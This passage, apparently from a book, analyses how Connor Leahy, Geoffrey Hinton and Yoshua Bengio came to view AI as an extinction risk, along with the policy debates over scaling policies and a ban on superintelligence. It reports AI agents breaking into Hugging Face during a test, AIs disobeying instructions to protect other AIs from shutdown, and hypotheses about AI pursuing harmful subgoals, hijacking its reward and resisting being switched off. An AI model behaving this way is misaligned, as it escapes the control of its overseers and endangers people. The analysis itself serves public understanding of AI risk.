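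Leahy and Alfour called this lying, whatever the motive, because it predictably leaves people with false beliefs. They also called it "lying for personal gain", since the people who did it hoped to gain influence. They believed that in a saner world all AGI progress would already have stopped, and that there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying if it continued. They said many people in AI safety privately believed the same.

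Leahy and Alfour's main grievance was about responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and to hold back if it lacks the protections it has specified. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit led by the researcher Paul Christiano, had described its version as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used his company's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. As a result, Leahy and Alfour wrote, people kept telling them that they were a minority and that there was an acceptable way to go on scaling.

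They asked ARC and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to announce publicly that AGI progress should stop. They imagined safety staff at the laboratories repeating this, followed by any laboratory heads who believed it. They admitted that anyone who spoke out would suffer for it at first, but they thought silence made it harder for everyone else to speak. They told readers who felt trapped by the limits of what the public would accept that those readers were setting the limits themselves.

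The post drew 74 comments. Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. He often pointed out that building AI later and more slowly would lower the risk of catastrophe. But he thought coordinating to do this would be costly and politically difficult, so he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger. If that was his real view, he did not secretly favour an immediate stop.

A commenter who was friendly with many of the people accused thought Leahy and Alfour had misreported their beliefs, and said many of them thought measures short of a pause could bring the risk below 10%. The commenter put the chance of doom at roughly 35%, but below 5% if a regulator required well-designed scaling policies, partly because those policies would stop development where necessary. The commenter also doubted that a pause in training alone was clearly useful, since chips and methods would keep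 improving and developers could catch up quickly afterwards. In the commenter's view, a halt to chip production would be much better but extremely hard to arrange.

On this view, a person can fear AGI, wish for a slower world and sincerely prefer scaling policies. But another commenter pointed out that everyone might die before a stop became clearly necessary, and that without objective tests agreed to by all the companies, a worried company could always reason that pausing alone would achieve nothing.

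The commenter who had given the 35% estimate also defended the phrase "pragmatic middle ground", arguing that calling an option pragmatic does not imply that no better one exists. This is literally true. The critic replied that ARC's wording suggested that aiming for a pause was not sensible, which ARC had not argued for, and that something practical that predictably raises the risk is not pragmatic. Leahy and Alfour were complaining about what politicians took away from such phrases, and the literal defence doesn't answer that.

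Others attacked the definition of lying. One reader said he takes iron supplements every week and rarely mentions it, so most people believe something false about him, but nobody would call him a liar. Silence seems to become deceptive when the listener has asked, or has a strong reason to expect an answer. Commenters argued over the example of Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. When a US senator asked three witnesses about catastrophic risk from AI, the first two played it down, and Matheny then said he didn't know. Some readers thought he was talking only about how soon AGI might come. Others thought he had passed up a direct invitation to disagree, but could not agree whether that counted as a lie.

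One of Christiano's colleagues at ARC objected that people who accuse each other of bad faith can no longer take each other's words at face value. The colleague also pointed out that ControlAI, a group then campaigning against responsible scaling policies, had hired a truck to drive around Parliament Square in London playing a video of Christiano giving a 50% overall chance of doom. ControlAI's website did not then say who ran it, but later identified the director as Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture. The two men were demanding candour, and the anonymity of a campaign so close to them did not help their case.

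Another critic supported clear statements about risk but not public pressure on people to endorse a stop. This commenter argued that scientists helped the fight against climate change by saying the danger was real, but that pressuring them to endorse shrinking the economy hurt it. The commenter also said they would press a magic button that stopped all AGI progress for 50 years. Supporting a law is different, because the button would work perfectly and a government might enforce the law badly.

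Some of the comments support Leahy and Alfour. One reader who had talked to many people in AI policy said it was very common for people to hide the full extent of their worry. Another described people in AI governance who warned about AI-designed bioweapons but left out stranger-sounding fears they also held. People in AI safety were therefore probably more worried than they sounded, but this does not show that most of them secretly wanted an immediate stop, as Leahy and Alfour alleged.

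### From the company to the campaign

In 2024 Leahy, Alfour, Miotti, Chris Scammell and Adam Shimi published *The Compendium*, which collects their arguments about the race to build AGI and what people should do to avoid a catastrophe. The heads of both Conjecture and ControlAI worked on it, so the company and the campaign were close before Leahy changed jobs. Leahy has also testified to a committee of Canada's House of Commons.

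In March 2026 Leahy announced in the essay *Conjecture: A Retrospective* that the company was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, where he had been an adviser. Nearly four years had passed of the five-year timeline he gave in 2022. By then he doubted that interpretability would help without outside control of the AI companies, and his alternative design could not restrain anyone who did not adopt it, both of which are reasons to turn to governments.

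Leahy now runs ControlAI's work in the United States. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* describes him as the founder of a community that "built the first open-source LLMs". This description is generous, since OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in 2019, before that community, EleutherAI, existed. The description also shows that the campaign values him partly for having built the technology he wants to limit. ControlAI says he has briefed the governments of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore, among others, on the risk of extinction.

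In *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI's central demand is that governments prohibit the development of superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, from September 2026, Miotti calls for a national ban in the United States and an international policy to prevent and deter anyone from building superintelligence anywhere, starting with bilateral agreements. Other AI development, including for defence, would continue.

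Miotti defines superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. If a law used this definition, a developer could claim that its system was controllable and so fell outside the ban. According to Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*, a British bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced that month defines superintelligence as a system that "could disempower state authorities". This avoids the problem, but a regulator would still have to judge what a system could do before anyone had built it.

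Miotti says that ControlAI has shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties, and he points to Sobel's bill and a similar American one from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. This does not show that either bill came from ControlAI's draft. ControlAI's website also links to a December 2025 *Guardian* article about scores of British parliamentarians who joined a call to regulate the most powerful AI systems, which is easier to support than a ban. These are signs that politicians are listening, but no country has yet passed the law that ControlAI wants.

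Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to go further than banning superintelligence and also pause advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Miotti opposes slowing all AI down and says that merely slowing the approach to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat. That is hard to reconcile with Leahy's 2022 view that researchers would solve alignment if they had a hundred years, because if more time helps, slowing down helps at least a little. Miotti's claim holds only if any slowdown companies might agree to would be far too short, or if extra time would not produce a solution.

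### The 2021 argument and the present one

Leahy still uses most of the premises from EleutherAI's 2021 argument for releasing large models, but he now uses several of them to support the opposite conclusion.

| Premise in 2021 | Leahy's position by 2026 | What it supports now |
|---|---|---|
| A capable AI might resist its owners' control | Kept | A ban |
| Scaling up existing designs might be enough for transformative AI | Kept | Acting soon |
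| Other people can copy the technology | Kept, and applied to rival states | A worldwide ban |
| Existing models are not world-ending, so there is time to study them | Now emphasises how little time is left | Acting before the next stages |
| Safety researchers need access to large models | Weakened | Little |
| Nobody should release a model of unprecedented size | Extended from releasing to building | A ban |
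| Nothing can be done to stop AI development | Dropped | – |

Leahy's belief that AI is dangerous has changed the least. In 2021 he was already explaining why a robot that fetches coffee might resist being switched off. Ashby reports him saying that superintelligence is "not a weapon or tool" but an adversary that would destroy whichever nation built it. When EleutherAI discussed models of GPT-3's size, it had worried most about malicious users. If the machine itself is the danger, the builder's good intentions matter much less.

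The belief that scaling might be enough to produce dangerous AI once gave EleutherAI a reason to publish, because it made existing models worth studying. If that belief is right, a company could build dangerous AI by spending more money, without a scientific discovery that might never come. Leahy still thinks the current path leads there, as he and Alfour wrote in 2024, but he has far less faith that studying early models will make later ones safe.

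EleutherAI and ControlAI also drew different conclusions from the expectation that others will build the same technology. EleutherAI reasoned that keeping GPT-3 secret protected nobody, since others would soon build their own. ControlAI reasons that banning superintelligence in only one country protects nobody, for the same reason, so the ban must be international. One person can consistently think that secrecy is useless when rivals can copy a product and that a treaty is useful because it binds those rivals.

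Leahy now gives much less weight to researchers' access to large models. He never said that researchers gain nothing from studying them, but by 2022 he feared that publishing the results might speed up development, and in 2023 he expected companies to misuse the results. The ban he now supports wouldn't affect open release of ordinary models, so EleutherAI could publish GPT-NeoX-20B again without breaking it.

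EleutherAI made one exception to releasing its models, which was that it would not release one with a quadrillion parameters. That exception is now close to the centre of Leahy's case for a ban. ControlAI defines the forbidden system by its abilities instead of its size, which makes more sense, and objects to anyone building it. A builder who took the exception seriously in 2021 could therefore support a ban in 2026 without deciding that the earlier releases were a mistake.

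In early 2021, Leahy told VentureBeat that models would keep growing and nothing could be done about it. He later dropped that premise, which required him only to decide that governments could act, not to revise his estimate of the danger. By 2023 he was telling his allies that their own silence made a stop look impossible. He had some evidence, since politicians, company heads and the public were by then discussing extinction openly.

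However, the copying EleutherAI described still makes a ban difficult to enforce, because inspectors would have to watch more and more builders as training got cheaper.

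## Geoffrey Hinton, 2015–2026: the argument that changed his estimate of the danger

Geoffrey Hinton's worry also centres on copying, in his case machines copying what they have learned to one another. Hinton began working on neural networks in the early 1970s, when most AI researchers thought they were nonsense. He helped introduce backpropagation, the method a training program uses to work out how to adjust each parameter. In 2012 he and his students built an image-recognition program that far outperformed its competitors, and according to Fakti.bg's *Geoffrey Hinton*, Google bought his company the same year for $44 million.

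Unlike Leahy, who was afraid of AI before he trained a large model, Hinton had worked on neural networks for about fifty years before he warned the public that they might wipe people out.

### The view he gave up

In 2015 Hinton gave the keynote talk at a Royal Society meeting in London. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) records a conversation there between him and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who had written *Superintelligence*. Hinton said he expected AI on a par with people "no sooner than 2070", and that he was in "the camp that is hopeless" because he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research anyway, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The phrase reminded the reporter of Robert Oppenheimer, who had called the atomic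 bomb "technically sweet".

The reporter then asked whether people could control an AI. Hinton said that was like asking whether a child can control his parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring", but he knew of no good record of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones.

Eight years before he left Google, Hinton doubted that people could control a machine cleverer than themselves. He was 67 and thought such a machine was at least 55 years away, which is presumably why the doubt didn't trouble him more.

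Hinton gave a fuller account in Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews with 23 leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs. Ford let his interviewees revise their answers, so these are considered views. Hinton thought a machine might hold a two-hour conversation as well as a person in 10 to 100 years, and saw only a very small chance of it before the end of the next decade. He expected reasoning to come late. He considered nuclear war and a disgruntled graduate student making a deadly virus much bigger threats to humanity's existence than AI, and said people should worry about those instead of "ultra-intelligent systems". He thought countries would be crazy not to keep up with AI.

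Hinton was a Google vice president when he said this, but working for Google had not stopped him from telling Bostrom in 2015, with a journalist listening, that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. That makes it less likely that he was playing down the danger for his employer, and more likely that his opinion changed and not only his willingness to state it. The printed record from 2015 and 2018 is better evidence that his opinion changed than his later memories would be.

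### Leaving Google

Hinton announced in early May 2023, aged 75, that he was leaving Google. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* cites Hinton's age and a change of mind about humans and digital intelligence as reasons. According to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, he left so he could speak freely about the risks of AI. These reasons are compatible, but a resignation at 75 is weaker evidence of alarm than a much younger researcher's would be.

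Two days after the New York Times reported his departure from Google, Hinton told a technology conference that he had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain. He now saw AI as a relatively imminent threat to human existence, MIT Sloan reported. He also told Reuters that AI had become a bigger threat to people than climate change, according to Fortune (2023).

Hinton kept his older fears about what people would do with AI. In October 2023, Fortune described mass unemployment as his biggest immediate worry and military uses as a longer-term one. In a later podcast interview, he said that people misusing AI accounted for "most of the risks and all of the short-term risks". But he had also come to fear the machines themselves, a danger he had told people in 2018 not to worry about.

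In *The Godfather in Conversation*, a University of Toronto interview from the time of his warnings, Hinton explains that the kind of digital intelligence behind ChatGPT and Google's PaLM may have an unexpected advantage because of the way digital models share knowledge.

### How copies pool what they learn

Start with a thousand identical copies of a model, each on its own machine, and give every copy different text to read. Each copy works out, for every one of its parameters, which small change would have reduced its own penalty. The machines send these results to one another and average them, and every copy makes the same average change. The copies are then identical again, and each has learned something from the text that the other 999 read. For a single parameter *w* and *N* copies, one round is

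*w*(new) = *w* − *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *N*

where *gᵢ* measures how quickly copy *i*'s penalty rises as *w* increases, the last term in the sum belongs to the last copy, and *η* is the learning rate, the size of each step.

This works because any given parameter does the same job in every copy, which is not true of the connections in different brains. Hinton told Ford in 2018 that "there's no way that you can give me your connection strengths", and that they would be no use to him because his network is not exactly the same as anyone else's. People have to teach each other by example, showing how they respond to a situation so that others can learn to respond the same way. He thought Donald Trump's tweets worked like this, teaching followers a way to react more than telling them facts.

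A rough calculation shows the size of the gap. Suppose that a 20-word sentence carries about 100 bits of information, and that a model has a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each. One round of sharing can then carry 16 trillion bits, as much as 160 billion sentences. Someone who spoke a sentence every five seconds, without sleeping, would take about 25,000 years to say that much.

This comparison overstates the machines' advantage. Much of what the copies send is redundant or noise, and engineers can compress it heavily without harming the training much. A sentence also achieves more than its 100 bits suggest because it draws on what the listener already knows. For example, a driver who hears that a bridge is closed can replan a whole journey. But even if only one bit in a million were useful, each round would still match 160,000 sentences, and a training run has many thousands of rounds.

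Brains use much less energy than the computers that train large models. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single training chip draws several hundred, and developers use thousands of them. Part of the reason is that digital computers have to be exact. Making every machine's circuits produce the same result takes power, but it allows a model's parameters to run on any suitable computer. If one computer breaks, its owner can load the same parameters onto another. A brain does not have to match any other brain, so it can use slow, imprecise cells and learn whatever connection strengths suit them. Those strengths are useless in any other brain, so whatever a person has not taught others is lost when they die. Hinton calls this mortal computation.

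Little of this was new in 2023. Developers had been averaging changes across copies of a model for years, and Hinton already had most of the argument in 2018, when he was telling people to worry about viruses. In the interview that year, he said that people cannot hand over their connection strengths, and that advanced AI would need communities of systems, which together could learn from far more data than one system could see.

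He seems to have had no reason to think that this made machines better learners than brains until the new chatbots gave him one. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, a hundred times as many as the model in the example above, yet a chatbot could answer questions on more subjects than any one person. If a much smaller network holds more knowledge, perhaps its way of learning is better.

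That step is open to dispute, because the chatbot had read far more than anyone could in a lifetime and may have learned less from each page. If so, the argument still shows that having many copies is an advantage, which is alarming, but it leaves open whether a machine can learn as well as a person from a few examples. Copies also can't share knowledge that none of them has found. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was not alarmed by the same models.

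### From knowing more to taking over

If Hinton is right about learning, sharing parameters gives a reason to expect very capable AI, and to expect it early. But a machine that knows more than any person need not try to take control of anything. His argument that AI could be catastrophic also needs his 2015 view that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, and some reason to think that the AI's aims would conflict with ours.

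Hinton traces the conflict between AI and people to subgoals, the intermediate aims that a system works out for itself in pursuit of its given goal. On 16 September 2026, he addressed a briefing on AI for senators at the US Capitol. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, published ten days later, reports his view that AI may derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people, even if nobody with bad intentions is using it. Hinton says these systems currently care mainly about achieving whatever goal they are given, and not about our well-being.

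This is the reasoning behind Leahy's coffee-fetching robot. Hinton could have heard it years earlier. The New Yorker article in which he appears describes Bostrom's version, where a system told only to win a game might gather resources and prevent anyone from turning it off.

The strength of the subgoal argument depends on what developers build. A model that only predicts the next word of a document has no lasting goal from which to derive others, but companies now train models to finish long tasks by themselves, and those models come much closer to having one. In October 2026 Hinton pointed to the attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI agents as something that "used to be the domain of science fiction", according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*. The agents were taking a test, and they added the break-in themselves.

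The attack supports the claim about subgoals better than the claim about sharing. The agents coordinated by writing to each other on their message board, which is slower than merging their parameters, and they apparently didn't need the faster method to cause trouble.

Copying also helps developers, who can restore an old version of a model or put the same model through ten thousand tests. Nobody can do either with a human employee. But the tests are only informative if the model behaves the same way outside them, and any fault in the model is present in every copy.

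In 2015, Hinton's one exception to his rule about intelligence and control was a mother and her baby. In 2025 he drew on that exception to propose that developers build something like maternal care into AI, so that a superintelligence would look after people even though it didn't need them.

Mothers evolved to care for their children, but nobody knows how to build that care into a neural network. Getting a system to care about people reliably is an instance of the alignment problem. If it could be done, the care might last. Bostrom told Ford that a sufficiently advanced system would protect its goals from change, since a later version with different goals would not pursue the present ones. By the same reasoning, a system with a slightly wrong idea of care would protect that idea too, making the mistake permanent.

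A baby also has only limited control. It can get fed by crying, but its mother decides where they live. If Hinton's proposal worked, people might be safe and well treated without being in charge, which is different from what a developer promises by saying it will keep humans in control.

### Dates and odds

Hinton's estimates of how long all this will take have shortened a great deal.

| When he spoke | What he was asked or talking about | His answer |
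|---|---|---|
| 2015 | AI on a par with people | No sooner than 2070 |
| 2018 | A machine that converses as well as a person for two hours | Probably 10 to 100 years |
| May 2023 | A threat to human existence | Relatively imminent |
| October 2026 | Time left to adapt to "alien beings" | A couple of years |

He was talking about different things each time, so the dates aren't directly comparable, but the direction is clear. The last answer comes from a Guardian interview of 13 October 2026, which *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises.

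Hinton's latest shift came partly from the forecasts of Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whom Leahy and Alfour had criticised in 2023. 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, a Bulgarian newspaper report that relies on the Daily Mail, covers Hinton's warning to European politicians at a meeting in Dublin. Hinton said that until recently he had expected these risks in about a decade. He began to consider that they might come much sooner after learning that Christiano saw a high risk of losing control within three years, and a real one within six to twelve months. Deferring to Christiano may be sensible, since he has spent much longer on the subject, but it means the two men's views are not independent evidence that trouble is coming soon.

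Hinton puts the risk of human extinction from AI over the next few decades at 10% to 20%, according to Constantin. In November 2026 he spoke only of a "significant chance", which could mean the same thing.

Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI developers use, told the podcast host Ezra Klein in September 2026 that the figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything specific. He said he gives numbers to convey that the risk is serious, and that nobody would get on a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing.

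Huang is right that the figure is not based on past cases. It is a judgement, as Hinton more or less concedes. But the complaint about his record is less damaging than it sounds, because his recorded errors from 2015 and 2018 were mostly underestimates of how fast AI would progress. He expected human-level AI after 2070 and thought reasoning would come late, and he now thinks machines that surpass people are very close. If his old forecasts are any guide, he may still be underestimating the pace.

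The bus comparison also has a weakness, because it assumes that staying off the bus is safe and means giving up little. A ban on superintelligence that halved a 10% risk of extinction would be worthwhile only if enforcing it carried less than a 5% chance of a comparable disaster, even before counting what people would lose by waiting. Hinton thinks they might lose a lot, since he also says that AI could bring "a wonderful future". His better argument is that a takeover can't be undone. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," he told the Guardian. Waiting usually leaves the option of building later, which makes it more attractive when someone is unsure.

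### What he asks for

Hinton wants governments to intervene, but he has asked for different things at different times. In May 2023 he thought people would probably be unable to limit AI development. The same month, he was the first signatory listed on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction that Leahy also signed. Sam Altman, listed fourth, could presumably sign because the statement calls for making the risk a priority without endorsing a particular policy.

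Hinton won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He criticised companies in his Nobel speech for chasing "short-term profits", according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. In October 2025 he and Bengio signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025).

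Hinton has said publicly that he supports a ban and that he doubts governments will adopt one, so Leahy and Alfour's complaint about silent allies doesn't apply to him.

Hinton's views on weapons suggest why he might want stricter limits on superintelligence. In 2018 he wanted countries to treat weapons that kill without a human decision as they treat chemical weapons. He did not expect a moratorium on research, because there had never been one on nerve agents, but international agreements had stopped countries from using those widely. Banning use while allowing research makes sense for a gas in a sealed container, but much less for a system that might escape the first time somebody runs it, so an agreement on superintelligence would have to cover building it.

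His other demands are milder. In a later Guardian interview he asked for an independent authority, something like the US Food and Drug Administration. Before releasing a model, companies would have to give it good statistical evidence that the model does more good than harm. According to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he compared the present arrangement to thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects before regulators stepped in.

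A licence to release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents broke out during a test. Drug trials don't carry this risk, since a drug can't spread by itself beyond the people who take it. Hinton seems to have seen this gap, or at least he signed a proposal that addresses it. On 13 October 2026 he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack and to record containment failures.

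These demands fit together if each applies to a different sort of system: tests before release for ordinary models, containment for dangerous ones and a prohibition on the most powerful. But Hinton has also told CNN, as Tom's Guide reports, that it would be "foolish" to continue development before people know how to live with these systems. Taken literally, that means pausing the whole frontier, which would make an agency that approves new models every few months pointless. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that he told Channel 4 News in November 2026 that he wanted to slow everything down. In the same interview he said he wanted strict rules in place before companies reach recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems develop their own successors without human help, which he thinks is close. His position is probably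 best summarized as slowing down, with a ban on the most powerful systems.

Hinton doesn't expect the companies to restrain themselves. He thinks Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg understand the risks but would rather have the money. He also rejects Anthropic's argument that a careful company should keep going in case China gets there first. He thinks governments share an interest in safety, since none of them would want an AI to escape control in another country. That gives rivals a reason to exchange safety research, which they can do without losing much advantage. It is a weaker reason to limit their own models, because each government gains if the others hold back and it doesn't.

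Hinton now says that people might have been better off never developing AI, although he adds that he is no "doomer". He feels a duty to use his reputation for the cause. He seems to be counting on an accident to frighten people. He compares the Hugging Face attack to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979 and expects an AI Chernobyl by the end of 2027, perhaps a temporary failure of financial or energy systems. 24 Chasa reports that he told Channel 4 that people might then come to their senses. The accident would have to be bad enough to move governments but still leave them able to act, and Hinton warns that an AI takeover would leave them unable to.

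## Yoshua Bengio, 2017–2026: from setting the question aside to signing for a prohibition

ChatGPT shook Yoshua Bengio first, and then Hinton's argument about machines that pool what they learn also persuaded him. Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and founded Mila, an AI research institute there. His work on attention, a way for a neural network to pick out the relevant parts of its input, led to the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

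In 2018 Hinton was telling people to worry about things other than AI threatening human survival. Bengio says that by 2019 he had read the argument that AI is such a threat and thought it deserved attention but could wait.

### A problem for the distant future

Bengio (2023) writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that for most of his career, which began in 1986, he gave no thought to harmful uses of AI because the field's results were so far from human abilities. As companies took over more of the work, he turned to AI's social effects. Discussions with social science colleagues led to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017–2018, and from 2020 to 2022 he led an international working group on responsible AI. He wanted rules against discrimination and a ban on weapons that kill without a human decision.

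He also read an early copy of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that people could lose control of superhuman AI. Bengio understood the argument but didn't feel that it had anything to do with his own career. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would probably work quite differently from existing systems, so designing safety measures for it seemed premature. He was glad that some people studied AI safety, and kept trying to give neural networks the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call "system 2". It never occurred to him that some code should not be made public, a question EleutherAI's volunteers were debating at the time.

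Bengio wrote this account after he changed his mind, so it is weaker evidence than Hinton's printed remarks from 2015 and 2018. But it is unflattering to him, and it fits his public work at the time, which concerned present harms. He told the same story in an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, saying he had known some of the arguments for AI safety but had not taken them seriously.

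### Five to twenty years

Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, according to TIME, and needed the whole winter and much of the spring of 2023 to adjust. At first he looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured, because he had not expected machines to master language so soon. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computation and data.

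Bengio had argued in his papers that neural networks lacked some ingredient for deliberate reasoning, and he had spent more than two years on a new training method that he hoped would supply it. He had two reasons to shorten his forecast. If scaling was enough to produce such reasoning, companies were already making progress toward it, and if it wasn't, researchers might soon find the missing ingredient. Outsiders could see the chatbots but had to rely on his judgment of the method, and researchers tend to be hopeful about their own methods.

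By August 2023, Bengio estimated with 90% confidence that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. He had signed the March letter asking for a pause. He had also concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent (a system that acts on its own to reach a goal) controllable, and that he had been racing to build one along with everybody else.

In May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, which he denies saying. He had said that the change was hard for people who had built their identity around bringing something good to society, and he later told TIME that it was like learning you have been building a bomb. In the 2025 talk he credited the change to love for his children and grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. That love probably does more to explain why he acted on his new forecast than why he made it. The grandchild was 20 months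 old in August 2023, and so was born about a year before ChatGPT came out.

### Goals that nobody chose

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, posted on 22 May 2023, Bengio (2023) defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. He assumes that brains are biological machines, so computers can in principle match them. He also assumes that a computer able to learn as well as a person would soon surpass people, because it could copy itself and read the whole internet. Developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, and a superintelligent system with a goal would be potentially rogue unless that goal strictly included the well-being of humanity.

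The simplest route is for somebody to build such a system on purpose, but most of the post is about how people could do it by accident.

An AI could cause harm through the subgoals it adopts, a danger Hinton also describes. Bengio's example is an AI told to fix the climate, which designs a virus because people are the main obstacle and its instructions were vague about harm. In a July 2024 post, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he explains why adding safety rules may not help. Suppose developers give a system a goal *G* and a set of rules *S* written in ordinary language. If there is an easy way to reach *G* that respects every reading of *S*, the rules work. If there isn't, a system that searches hard enough will find a reading of *S* that lets it reach *G*, much as a company's lawyers find a way to respect the letter of the law but not its intent. Legislators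 can close loopholes as they are found, but Bengio doubts that people would get many attempts against a superintelligence. Yudkowsky makes the same assumption when he argues that engineers could not learn from failure.

Another route is what researchers call wireheading. The name comes from an experiment in which an animal presses a lever that sends pleasure directly to its brain, and keeps pressing until it dies of hunger or thirst. An AI that could take over its own reward mechanism might similarly put keeping the reward coming above its task or safety rules, and anyone able to switch it off would then be an obstacle. Bengio compares this to a corporation lobbying for laws that raise its profits without doing anyone any good.

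Competition adds to the danger. Companies and armies will tend to pick systems that are more capable and need less supervision, and then copy whatever worked. This selection can lead to dangerous systems even if nobody involved wants them.

After the attack on Hugging Face, Bengio returned to the subject in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published on 11 September 2026. He now puts more weight on how companies train their models. People write to pursue their own goals, so a model that learns to imitate their text picks up patterns that reflect those goals. Developers then use reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The rewards end with training, but the model goes on behaving as if they were still coming. Bengio says words such as "seek" are shorthand here, as when people say a plant seeks sunlight, and that his argument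 does not require the system to have experiences.

He offers these explanations as hypotheses, and they are hard to tell apart. In a spring 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he discussed experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from being shut down. He doubted that reward could explain this, since the system seemed to gain nothing, and thought imitation of people was a better explanation. In September he wrote that cooperation between agents with overlapping goals follows from reward-seeking. Both could be right, since protecting another system and working with it are different behaviours. The difference matters because a developer would deal with imitation by changing how the model learns from text, and with reward-seeking by changing the trial-and-error stage.

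In his 2023 argument, Bengio sets a low bar by counting a system as potentially rogue if it *could* do catastrophic harm, as almost any superintelligence with imperfect goals could. He accepts that this does not show that anyone will build such a system, or that it would do the harm. The argument also leaves out the AI systems that people might use to defend themselves. He addressed these in 2024, in response to the claim that good people's AIs would outnumber bad people's. He replied that an AI with good owners may still behave badly, and that numbers may not matter if the attacker moves first. An AI that wanted to kill everyone could release a pathogen without any risk of infection to itself, while the defenders were still looking for a cure. This is a strong reply where attack is easier than defence, as it may be with pathogens, but it leaves open how many fields are like that.

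### Why researchers look away

Bengio wondered how rational colleagues who shared his values could disagree so strongly with him. Part of his answer, drawn from his own experience, is that most researchers want to see themselves as good people doing useful work, and it hurts to consider that the work might be greatly destructive. So they brush the thought aside or settle for a reassuring argument. Before 2023, he writes, he was "somehow looking the other way". Even after he had spoken out, on some days he wished he could look away again.

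He has since added that uncertainty about the risks makes it easy for a group of developers to convince themselves that they will find a solution, and that groupthink inside a company reinforces this belief. He told 80,000 Hours that wanting to feel good about his work biases him too. This may well be true, since he now runs an organisation that raises money on the premise that current methods are dangerous. Bengio asks both sides to examine their motives.

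Bengio distinguishes caution in science from caution in deciding what to do. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought there was a 10% possibility of a nuclear chain reaction and considered it conservative to play this down. Bengio sides with Leo Szilard, who considered it conservative to assume that it would happen and prepare. He rejects the comparison between worrying about AI and Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss makes even the tiniest probability decisive, because he thinks the probability of harm from AI is not tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm.

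By 2026 he was saying that even a 1% chance was unacceptable. But he rejects a world government that watches every citizen to prevent rogue AI, because he expects it would devote itself to keeping power.

### What he would ban

In May 2023 Bengio wrote that banning AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 from having autonomy and agency "would be a good start". The ban would have let developers build stronger models that only answer questions, but it would have prohibited most of what the leading companies have been trying to build since.

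His 2024 post covers enforcement in more detail. Countries sign treaties when they have a common interest and can check on one another, and he thinks a rogue AI is in nobody's interest. Checking is harder, because software is easy to change and hide. He suggests building controls into the few kinds of chip that can train the most capable models, so that they run only code approved by an authority that all parties have chosen. This could fail if training became far cheaper, or if someone stole a finished model, since running a model takes much less computing power than training it.

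Bengio's position on open release is close to EleutherAI's for current models but far from it for future ones. In 2024 he thought publishing models was plausibly still doing more good than harm, because it let academics study safety. But he compares publishing an AGI to publishing the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus, and he thinks elected governments, not company heads, should decide where to draw the line. He suggests giving trusted researchers controlled access to the code, with technical measures to stop them from taking it away, which would meet much of EleutherAI's demand for access. He says the question of whether shared knowledge is always good is painful for him.

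Bengio signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. BetaKit reports that he added a comment saying that "to safely advance toward superintelligence", people must work out how to design systems incapable of harming people and give the public a stronger say. He evidently regards the ban as one that might one day be lifted if both conditions are met, and he is trying to meet the technical one himself.

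### A predictor with no stake in the answer

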